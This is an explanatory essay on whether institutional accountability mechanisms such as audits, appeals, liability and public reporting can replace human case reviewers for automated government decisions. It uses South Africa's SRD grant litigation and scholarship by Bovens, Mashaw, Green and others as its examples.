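# Institutional accountability as a substitute for a human decision-maker in each case

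## What it means to hold a decision to account

Institutional accountability means holding an organisation to account for how its decision system performs, through audits, impact assessments, liability, appeals and public reporting. It exists alongside an older safeguard, the case reviewer, a person who decides or approves an individual case before the decision takes effect. Government agencies, insurers, online platforms and employers now make many decisions about people without a case reviewer. A computer program checks an application against a set of rules, or scores it with a statistical model, and the result goes straight to the person concerned. A decision that takes effect without meaningful human involvement is called a solely automated decision. People disagree about whether institutional accountability can replace the case reviewer.

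A large example is South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which the South African Social Security Agency launched in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, and the income limit is R624, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). Under regulations of April 2022, people can apply only online, and software looks for income in their bank accounts and in government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Gaffley is not a neutral observer, because *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* reports that his organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance,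 joined the litigation over the grant as a friend of the court (an outside party that assists the judges).

Suppose that an unemployed woman receives R700 on behalf of a neighbour who has no bank account. The software counts the deposit as income and refuses her the grant. No official considered her case, so she cannot ask one to explain the refusal. She can appeal, but only online, and allAfrica (2026) reported that the High Court in Pretoria found that the appeals process repeated the same problems. It is also unclear which organisation refused her. *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (May, 2026) found that the Department of Social Development and the agency contract commercial banks to check applicants' income. Holding the refusal to account requires knowing who must answer to her, and how.

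The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants went to court over the SRD grant regulations in July 2023. In January 2025 the North Gauteng High Court held, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), that the regulations had placed barriers in the way of eligible applicants. According to the claimants' own summary, in the Institute's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court found both the online-only application and the bank and database checks unlawful. The government appealed, so the ruling may not stand. In August 2026 it told the Supreme Court of Appeal that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. Even if the ruling stands, the government had to justify only its regulations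 in court, and a woman with R700 in her account could read the whole judgment without learning why her own application failed.

### Bovens's definition

"Accountability" is a loose word in politics, where it can mean anything from openness to good manners. In 2007 Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gave it a narrow sense that researchers can test against actual practice. Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, treats accountability as a social relation. An actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning the person or body to whom it owes the account. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or an entire organisation, so each element has two readings:

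| Element | When the actor is a case reviewer | When the actor is an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | A supervisor, an appeal body, a professional body | A court, an auditor, a regulator, parliament |
| Duty to explain | Why this deposit counted as income | Why the rules count any deposit as income, and how often that is a mistake |
| Questioning | What the reviewer looked at and what she set aside | What the organisation knew about errors, and what it told its contractors to check |
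| Judgment | This refusal was right or wrong | The system is lawful or unlawful, good enough or not |
| Consequences | A new decision for the applicant; correction or discipline for the reviewer | Compensation, a fine, an order to change the system, a minister's resignation |

The definition does not require a human to have made the decision. Bovens describes a strategy of corporate accountability, in which a court holds the organisation itself to account for the collective outcome. The court then need not work out which official did what, which is often very hard in a large organisation (the problem of many hands). Institutional accountability could therefore replace the case reviewer, because an organisation that can explain the decision, take questions and suffer consequences meets the definition without her.

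Accountability is complete only if all its elements are present, and the one most often missing is consequences. Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction the actor is merely supplying information, though some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. He still prefers the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without being able to impose formal sanctions. The consequences may also come from someone other than the forum. An audit office can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce its recommendations, so parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the head of the agency. For a refused applicant, this route is indirect, and the better-run agency it produces may not reopen her file.

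### Accuracy, transparency and moral responsibility

Accountability is a relationship between people or bodies, and it can exist whether or not the decisions involved are accurate. An agency could refuse only those who do not qualify and still owe nobody an explanation, while an agency with a poor error rate may have to defend it before a court and a parliamentary committee. People hope that accountability will lead to accuracy, since officials who expect questions tend to prepare for them. Bovens makes room for this effect when he notes that actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust their policies. Whether this happens in a given agency is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the definition of accountability.

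Transparency falls short for another reason. Open government gives forums the information they need, but Bovens points out that it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. If the South African agency published every line of its bank-checking software, the woman with the R700 would learn that deposits count as income, but nobody would be obliged to hear her explain that the money was her neighbour's.

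Moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame, is easy to confuse with accountability because the words are so close in meaning. Dutch distinguishes *verantwoordelijkheid* from *verantwoording* much as English now distinguishes responsibility from accountability, but even the Dutch words are closely related in meaning, as Bovens (2007) observes in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*. Still, either blame or accountability can exist without the other. A department may have to compensate people although none of its staff behaved badly, and a manager who ignored warnings may deserve blame but never face a forum. Holding an organisation to account does not depend on finding a guilty person inside it, though some of the people it harmed may want one found.

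### Five institutional mechanisms

In an audit, an auditor examines a decision system, or a sample of its decisions, against a stated standard. The auditor is the forum, usually together with whoever receives the report, such as parliament for a national audit office. Audits take place after the decisions have been made, and if auditors open individual files, they do so to learn how the system performs.

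Organisations write an impact assessment before they use a system, when there are no cases to examine. It documents whom the system may harm and how they will limit the harm. The forum is a regulator or other oversight body, if one reads the assessment. Impact assessment fits awkwardly in the group because Bovens regards accountability as retrospective and classes direction in advance as control. The more recent *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise places accountability mainly after the event. An impact assessment becomes part of an accountability relationship when somebody later holds the organisation to what it wrote.

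Organisational liability is the legal duty of an organisation, as distinct from an employee, to pay for wrongful decisions or suffer a penalty for them. The forum is a court or a regulator, which acts after the decision. A claim can concern one person's loss or the conduct of an entire programme. Bovens reported in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal punishment, although civil and administrative liability usually applied.

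In an appeal, the affected person asks the organisation or an outside body, such as a tribunal, to review the decision. Whoever hears the appeal is the forum. They consider one case, after the decision and only if the affected person asks. They normally make a new decision for that person, which no audit or register does.

Public reporting means publishing what systems an organisation uses and how they perform, in registers, inventories or statistics. Its forum is the public, in practice journalists, researchers and interest groups, who mostly see systems in aggregate and already in use. Bovens leaves open whether such arrangements amount to full accountability, because the forum often lacks the power to judge and sanction. It may also lack information. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with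 authority to automate decisions and, from public sources, could not identify 74 per cent of them as doing so.

### Accountability for a case and accountability for a system

Of these mechanisms, only appeals and some liability claims deal with a single person's case. An account of how a system performs doesn't explain the decision in a particular case. The government expected about 18.3 million people to qualify for the South African grant. If the checks wrongly refused one in a hundred of them, about 183,000 people would be refused. An auditor might call that one per cent error rate tolerable, and could be right by the standard the audit applied, but none of those people could learn from the rate why they were refused.

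Correcting cases one at a time has the opposite weakness. An appeal body could restore the grant to every applicant who proved that a deposit was a loan, while the rule that treats deposits as income stayed in force and people who never appealed kept losing their grants. A case reviewer has the same limitation if she works through her files without seeing a pattern, or sees one and has nobody to report it to.

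The South African judgment addressed both the system and individual cases. The court struck down the regulations that authorised the automated checks. *Breaking barriers* (2025), a note from the law firm Fasken, records that the court also required that refused applicants be able to bring new information to an appeal. Without new evidence, an appeal would rest mostly on the data that produced the refusal.

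### Three arrangements that people confuse

An agency can truthfully claim "human oversight" under any of three arrangements that give the affected person quite different protection, and debates about "keeping a human involved" often fail to distinguish them. In the first, a human decides every case before the decision takes effect, perhaps with a recommendation from software. In the second, software decides and a human reviews only the cases that someone appeals. In the third, no human reviews any case, even on appeal, and people deal only with the system as a whole by writing its rules, auditing it and answering for it in court.

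Even when a human is said to decide every case, they may do so in name only. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, a program sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they would get. Advisers at the employment offices could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Review is nominal when, as here, the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to reach a different result. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. It also warns against adding a human to deflect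 accountability for the system's decisions. Comparing institutions with a case reviewer therefore means comparing them with the reviewer an agency actually employs, who may be much less effective than the one described in its policies.

Real agencies also mix the arrangements. At the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, software handles several benefits from application to payment, beginning with temporary parental benefit in 2005. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), the agency's report to its government, describes the steps. The program opens a case and tests it against the rules. If the information is complete and the applicant meets every condition, the program approves the claim and the benefit is paid. Otherwise the case goes to an officer, who learns the reason and either completes the file or makes the decision. Omitting human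 review of approvals is sensible, since few people complain about receiving a benefit, although a mistaken payment can lead to a demand for repayment later. South Africa automated refusals too, so nobody looked at the bank statements of the people who most needed a human reviewer.

In a genuine review, a case reviewer checks the facts, hears from the applicant, notices circumstances that the rules did not foresee, and stops a wrong decision before it does harm. Afterwards, a forum can question her. Institutions may be able to perform some of these functions but not others, and which ones may depend on whether a human still hears appeals.

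Governments already face this choice across millions of decisions. Thirteen Swedish agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated, none with artificial intelligence, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). Reviewing each automated decision for five minutes would occupy about 6,300 people full-time, at 1,600 hours a year each. Five minutes may be enough to review a decision on a learner's driving permit, but it is little time to establish who owns the R700 in a bank account.

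## The argument for holding the institution to account instead of the reviewer

American lawyers argued about how to hold benefits agencies to account long before software decided claims. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's payments. According to Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the premise was that court-like procedures would make agencies' decisions more accurate. But a hearing corrects a decision only if the claimant asks for one. In *Justice for the Welfare Recipient*, Handler used 20 years of appeal records to explain why hearings had not worked in Wisconsin, even though the state had long offered many of the features reformers wanted.

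### Managing the quality of all decisions

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observed in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) that claimants often lacked the money or help to pursue a hearing. It therefore recommended another remedy. Agencies should set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against those standards, and use the results to improve. The measurements should show which office or official made a mistake, and whether the cause was poor reasoning, missing evidence or faulty procedure.

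Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, gave this idea a legal basis in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). He argued that due process should cover how an agency manages the quality of its decisions as well as the hearings it offers, and that courts could enforce it. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his study of US disability benefits, he described three competing models of administrative justice. *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024) lists them as bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and moral judgment. Under bureaucratic rationality, a good decision applies the programme's rules accurately at a reasonable cost. Professional treatment means serving the client's needs, as a doctor would, and moral judgment means hearing the claimant and deciding what she deserves, as in a trial. Institutional accountability suits bureaucratic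 rationality best, because an agency can measure accuracy and cost across its whole caseload, but it is much harder to tell from a sample of files whether anyone listened to the claimant.

In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) concluded that an agency should concentrate on clear errors. He thought it too simple to weigh the cost of accuracy against the dollar value of claims. The average disability claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so by that method getting one more decision in a hundred right would be worth $300 per claim and would justify spending 60 per cent more on administration. But a benefit moves money from taxpayers to a claimant without destroying it, so the harm of a wrong decision is not its dollar value. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. Classing an Olympic champion as disabled, or a patient in a coma as fit for work, is a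 serious and obvious error. When a 55-year-old has high blood pressure and a bad back, officials may reasonably disagree, and a mistake in either direction harms society less and is harder to detect. Mashaw also suggested that hearings before independent judges, who mostly saw close cases, served mainly to make the outcome legitimate.

Timing also matters, because checking a decision before payment delays the claimant. Mashaw assumed 100,000 decisions a year and benefits that last 60 months. If checking before payment removed errors from 2 per cent of cases and checking afterwards from only 1 per cent, the later check would leave 60,000 extra months of wrong decisions. Holding back 5 per cent of cases for three months would cause at most 15,000 months of delay. The early check looked better on these invented figures, but the agency checked afterwards. Mashaw suspected that it did not want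 to further delay people who had already waited for a hearing.

Mashaw was more troubled by agencies that checked only awards. An official in such an agency learns that she may be criticised for a mistaken award but not for a mistaken refusal, so she has a reason to refuse more people. Yet regional reviewers of some disability claims had found 20 per cent more errors in refusals than in awards. By 1980 he also doubted that courts were best placed to supervise quality assurance. He imagined an independent "super-bureau" that would monitor benefit agencies, hear complaints about their systems and give binding advice on reform. It would not concentrate on individual refusals, so the South African woman with R700 in her account would still have to take her case elsewhere.

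Quality assurance can become a formality, just as case review can. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals in which staff attorneys checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of draft decisions for legal errors. The checked cases fared no better than the rest, and Ames and colleagues concluded that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Mashaw's theory therefore needs someone outside the agency who can find out whether the agency's quality assurance works.

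### From officials to system designers

Automation strengthened the case for looking at the system, because it changed who inside an agency makes the important choices. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants and had great discretion. A girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

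Computers were first used in the mid-1960s, to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central agency issues a fixed fine with no further human involvement. A driver who proved that a road sign was missing might once have got a lower fine, but the new law did not allow it. Drivers could still appeal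 to the prosecutor, though few did.

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases themselves. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work with a computer that has already structured the decision, and a system-level bureaucracy is fully automated. Discretion remains even there, because the designers, legal staff and IT experts decide, once for everybody, what a vague term in the law means and which databases to link. The designers of the student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A case reviewer who checked each file against the program would have approved the same mistake every time.

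Danielle Citron described a similar problem in American law in *Technological Due Process* (2008). An agency traditionally offers a hearing when it decides one person's case, and invites public comment when it makes a general rule. An automated system makes rules and decides cases at the same time, because it applies a programmer's interpretation of a rule to individual cases. The ordinary procedures for hearings and public comment are not well suited to examining that interpretation.

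Bovens and Zouridis want parliament to be able to check how designers turn a law into software. They propose a review before new rules take effect, and inspections afterwards by the national audit office or a separate supervisor. Agencies would also publish their decision trees so that citizens and interest groups could challenge them. These measures would apply to the whole system because Bovens and Zouridis believe that in a large welfare state accountability is "no longer feasible in each concrete case".

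Bovens and Zouridis do not recommend a system without people, however. A computer that applies rules too rigidly can make arbitrary decisions, because it ignores facts that matter. Mashaw saw the same problem with a grid that would decide disability claims by age, education, work experience and physical capacity. It would make decisions consistent, but a claimant who would have lost at 44 might win at 45. The US agency adopted a grid but gave officials ways to depart from it. Bovens and Zouridis likewise propose hardship clauses, and a charter under which a member of staff would assess a citizen's situation on request.

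On accuracy, Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it supported only part and officials relied on it too heavily. They infer that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three forms, but one study is weak support for that conclusion. They also confine their argument to large agencies that apply detailed rules, and leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing.

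### Blaming the person nearest the machine

A reviewer who has little control over a system may still be blamed when it fails. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly protect the technology by absorbing the moral and legal blame.

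*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief chose to use such software in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

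In Bovens's terms, the department called the wrong actor to account. Removing the officers from the process would not alone have corrected this, because someone would still have needed the power to question the chief and impose consequences.

### A right to a good system

If the designers and managers make the choices that matter, perhaps people should have a right to a good system rather than to a human decision-maker. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends this position in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, the chance to participate and the wish for an individual, reasoned decision, and concluded that none of them justifies one. He proposed instead a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

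In statistics, a calibrated system produces probabilities that match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If software rates 1,000 applicants as 90 per cent likely to be ineligible, about 900 of them should turn out to be ineligible. If the system failed this test, an applicant could challenge it without showing that anyone had misread her file.

Calibration in this narrow sense would give her little protection. Software that gave every applicant the average chance of qualifying would be perfectly calibrated but would not help tell applicants apart. A system may also be calibrated for the population as a whole and badly wrong about a small group. Even if it is calibrated for every group, an agency that refuses those 1,000 applicants will turn away 100 eligible people while the software works as intended. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he holds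 that decisions requiring ethical judgment or attention to context need a human.

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, makes a related argument about online platforms in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She thinks a platform's most important choices come before it reviews any particular post, when it designs its rules and automated tools and decides which mistakes it would rather make. Regulators and academics tend to picture the removal of posts as a series of small court cases and so ask platforms to offer more appeals, which Douek considers misguided. A stricter filter for terrorist videos will also remove more news reports about terrorism, and an appeal over one video cannot settle how strict the filter should be. Douek would have platforms publish plans for moderation, report on how they carried them out, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for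 growth or lobbying. The argument is harder to apply to welfare benefits, because most people can wait longer for a post to be restored than for money to buy food.

### Green's objections to human oversight

Legislators still mostly rely on a human. Green collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, by which he means human judgment at the moment software produces a particular result. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions, and twelve of those explicitly let the person concerned ask for human intervention afterwards. Another fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term precisely.

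Green searched for recent laws, followed up academic and news articles, and deliberately included material on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, used in criminal courts and child protection. Ten of the fourteen documents on discretion concern those tools. Because the sample was not random, the survey is better evidence of how governments and vendors justify human oversight than of how common each approach is.

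Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. An institution can easily satisfy a law against "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve everything, and a right to human intervention helps only those who know about it and ask. Giving officials real discretion does not solve the problem, because in most of the studies Green cites, people deferred to bad advice and overrode good advice. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. But a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still outperform an official working alone.

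The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. The Austrian employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise. When the public objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that a human would review. Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change one, the court needed to know whether it was good enough to do so.

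Better reviewers would not fully answer Green's objections. Agencies usually buy software because it predicts more accurately than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. That may be harder than making the prediction themselves. Agencies also want consistency from the software and flexibility from the reviewer, without saying which should prevail. Even a reviewer who caught every error could not make it acceptable to use a system that violates people's rights. She might make the system harder to oppose, since the agency could point to her record.

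In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) puts more hope in improving review. He criticises American policymakers for confusing the presence of a human with human judgment. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it, and to make sure staff can override it in practice. Green is more pessimistic about the results but would require similar tests.

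### Green's two-stage alternative

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the review of each case to the decision to adopt the system. In the first stage, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify it in writing. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software, and Green mentions police facial recognition and predictive policing. For everything else, the agency must ask how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair for the task, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The tests should be stricter when errors would have more serious consequences.

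| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is not trustworthy | Humans decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| The algorithm is trustworthy | Software decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |

South Africa's income check would probably fall in the cell where humans decide alone, because the software lacks the judgment to work out whose money a deposit is.

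If the agency wants humans and software to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people and then testing the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the software, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group.

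In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the process for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

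Green criticizes human oversight, but he writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He keeps the decision with people where discretion matters or the software is doubtful. He accepts software deciding alone only where it is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, and warns that too much human involvement in those cases could make decisions worse. An agency that cited his survey as a reason to dismiss its case reviewers, but did not test and justify the system that replaced them, would be ignoring half his argument.

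The proposal has gaps. It operates mainly before an agency adopts a system, so, like an impact assessment, it depends on someone later questioning the agency's leaders about what they promised. Green expects a written justification to encourage such questioning. The proposal also does not directly help a person whom an approved system wrongly refuses. Green demands evidence that human oversight works but offers little comparable evidence for public approval, and he acknowledges that getting the public to participate in such decisions remains an open problem.

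### A worked example

The figures here and below are invented to help compare the safeguards. Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 3 per cent of them wrong. That is 30,000 wrong decisions and 970,000 correct ones.

Now suppose that case reviewers check every decision, catch 30 per cent of the errors and spoil 1 per cent of the correct decisions by changing them. They fix 9,000 errors and create 9,700, which leaves the agency with 700 more than it started with. If N is the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and s the share of correct decisions that they spoil, then:

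errors removed, net = N × [c × e − s × (1 − e)]

Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by about 32 to one, so reviewers must be more than 32 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one to fix more errors than they introduce. These reviewers are only 30 times as likely. At five minutes a case, they would also need about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 52 people.

Appeals do less but cost less. If 10 per cent of the people with wrong decisions appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, 2,400 errors disappear. With t for the take-up rate among these people and r for their success rate:

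errors corrected = N × e × t × r

An agency's published reversal rate differs from r because it also includes appeals by people whose decisions were correct. At the same success rate, take-up would have to reach 37.5 per cent for appeals to correct as many errors as the reviewers catch, which is 9,000.

An auditor who examines 2,000 randomly chosen cases can expect to find about 60 errors. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error, with n for the number of cases in the sample, is:

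margin = 1.96 × √[e × (1 − e) ÷ n]

The margin of error here is about 0.75 of a percentage point, so the auditor can estimate that between 2.25 and 3.75 per cent of all decisions are wrong. The size of the caseload hardly affects the margin, so the same sample would work almost as well for 100 million decisions. Halving the margin would require a sample of 8,000 cases.

But the agency has corrected only 60 decisions. To correct more, it must trace the errors to a cause and reopen past cases. Suppose a single faulty rule, such as one that counts loans as income, produced 40 per cent of the errors. Fixing the rule and reopening the cases it affected would correct about 12,000 decisions and prevent the same mistakes next year. This depends on the agency's records and on someone with the power to insist on it.

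The results change considerably with the assumptions:

| Safeguard and assumption | Errors fixed | New errors | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, original figures | 9,000 | 9,700 | +700 |
| Reviewers spoil 0.2% of correct decisions | 9,000 | 1,940 | −7,060 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 18,000 | 9,700 | −8,300 |
| Reviewers, with 1% of decisions wrong | 3,000 | 9,900 | +6,900 |
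| Reviewers, with 10% of decisions wrong | 30,000 | 9,000 | −21,000 |
| Appeals, original figures | 2,400 | 0 | −2,400 |
| Appeals, with 2% take-up | 480 | 0 | −480 |
| Appeals, with 50% take-up | 12,000 | 0 | −12,000 |
| Audit of 2,000 cases alone | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Audit, then reopening the 40% with one cause | about 12,000 | 0 | about −12,000 |

Reviewers are most useful when the system makes many errors. The same reviewers who remove 21,000 errors when a tenth of the decisions are wrong add nearly 7,000 when only one in a hundred is wrong. An agency could therefore have good reason to employ reviewers while a system is new and stop once it has improved, provided somebody keeps measuring its error rate.

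The zeros for appeals and audits are generous, because appeal bodies and auditors also make mistakes. If auditors recognised errors no better than these reviewers do, they would correctly flag 0.9 per cent of the sample, wrongly flag another 0.97 per cent, and report an error rate of about 1.9 per cent instead of 3. The margin of error does not account for these mistakes, because it covers only chance in the selection of cases. But auditors can spend longer on each case, since the 83,000 hours that the reviewers need would allow more than 41 hours for each of the 2,000 sampled cases.

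The table also counts all errors as equally harmful, and Mashaw would not. Reviewers may mostly catch glaring mistakes and introduce errors mostly in close cases. If each error they caught did twice the harm of each one they introduced, the original reviewers would be worth having despite the 700 extra errors. An agency that only counted errors could dismiss reviewers who were preventing the most harmful ones.

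### Errors that samples and appeals miss

A random sample can miss a serious problem that affects a small group. Suppose that 2,000 of the million people share a bank account with relatives, and that the software gets 40 per cent of their cases wrong. Those 800 errors add 0.08 of a percentage point to the overall error rate, far less than the audit's margin. A random sample of 2,000 cases would include about four of these people and, on average, 1.6 errors about them. The chance of including no such error is (1 − 0.0008)^2000, or about one in five. Even two of these errors among 60 in the sample would probably look like coincidence.

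If the auditor drew a separate sample of 200 people from the group, about 80 of the decisions would be wrong, making the problem obvious. But she would first have to suspect the group and be able to identify its members in the agency's records. Complaints or reviewers might alert her to it. If 52 reviewers shared the million cases evenly, each would see about 38 people with shared accounts in a year and about 15 wrong decisions about them. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors would notice four or five, scattered among more than 19,000 files. That reviewer might well miss the pattern unless the agency sent all such cases to the same person or compared its reviewers' findings.

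Appeals have a different weakness, because people seldom challenge mistakes in their favour. If 10,000 of the 30,000 errors were mistaken awards that nobody appealed, appeals would correct 1,600 errors instead of 2,400. An agency that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would see wrongful refusals but no wrongful awards, and might conclude that it was too strict. Mashaw worried about the opposite bias in agencies that checked only awards. Auditors can find both kinds of error if they sample both awards and refusals.

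## What a case reviewer provides that an institution may not

Several arguments for keeping case reviewers do not depend on accuracy, so an agency cannot decide whether to keep them by comparing error counts alone. A reviewer can answer a question, make an exception, report a fault or refuse an order. People may want these things even from a reviewer who makes as many mistakes as the software. Institutions can provide some of these things, but often only if a human still hears appeals.

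### Someone to question

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Tasioulas (2024) considers what people would lose if software replaced appeal judges. He responds to scholars such as Eugene Volokh, who holds that only the result matters and would accept a software judge if expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas argues that a decision can agree with the law by coincidence, and that people have reason to want a decision that the judge reached because of the law.

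A decision must therefore have reasons that an ordinary person can understand, that justify it in law, and that actually produced it. Software that learns from data can fail any of these requirements. Tasioulas mentions a program that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. It may have been right nearly every time, even though it wasn't relying on anything about the animals.

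A program that applies fixed rules can pass all the tests. The South African income check could send the woman with R700 in her account a notice that her deposits exceeded the limit of R624, which would give both the rule and the true cause of her refusal. An institution can therefore provide written reasons without a reviewer, at least where the program is simple.

However, she would want to reply that the money was her neighbour's, and a printed reason gives her no one who can consider her reply. Tasioulas calls the missing element answerability. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to a particular decision, and can stand behind that decision when the loser objects. The software's designers must also answer for it, but to everyone it affects as a group, which is less direct and personal. Tasioulas thinks answerability has value even for people who lose. He cites the psychologist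 Mandeep Dhami, who reported that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors, though Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.

An appeal hearing is the closest substitute for a case reviewer, because an official listens to the applicant, considers new evidence and gives reasons. It may serve her better than the original review, since a benefits officer with five minutes per file may never speak to her. Tasioulas has in mind judges who hear argument from both sides. But the applicant must wait for the hearing without the grant, the official is accountable only for the new decision, and someone who does not appeal has nobody to question.

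### Circumstances that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice. This is the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. It differs from consistency, which requires officials to treat like cases alike.

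Binns explains in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) why a better model would not solve the problem. Once designers have chosen which features of a person the model will use, everyone with the same features gets the same outcome. Adding features makes the groups smaller, but each applicant is still judged as a member of one. Any fact that the designers left out has no effect on the outcome. Binns admits that individual justice, taken strictly, is deeply impractical for anyone trying to automate decisions.

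An institution can narrow the gap considerably. Once it learns that people hold money for their neighbours, it can add a question about that to the form. In an example from Binns, a policymaker deciding which people count as similarly qualified gives more credit for an exam score if the person sat the exam in a second language. But somebody has to discover a circumstance before anyone can write a rule about it. Zacka (2017) argues similarly in *When the State Meets the Street* that, in public services in general, rules can settle only so much in advance, because an agency that tries to settle everything will prejudge cases it has not yet seen.

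The problem may be worse where society is already unjust. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that an algorithm's model of which cases are relevantly similar is too crude there for its decisions to be procedurally just. The software may treat two applicants with the same bank balance as alike, although one of them shares her account with relatives because no bank will give them their own.

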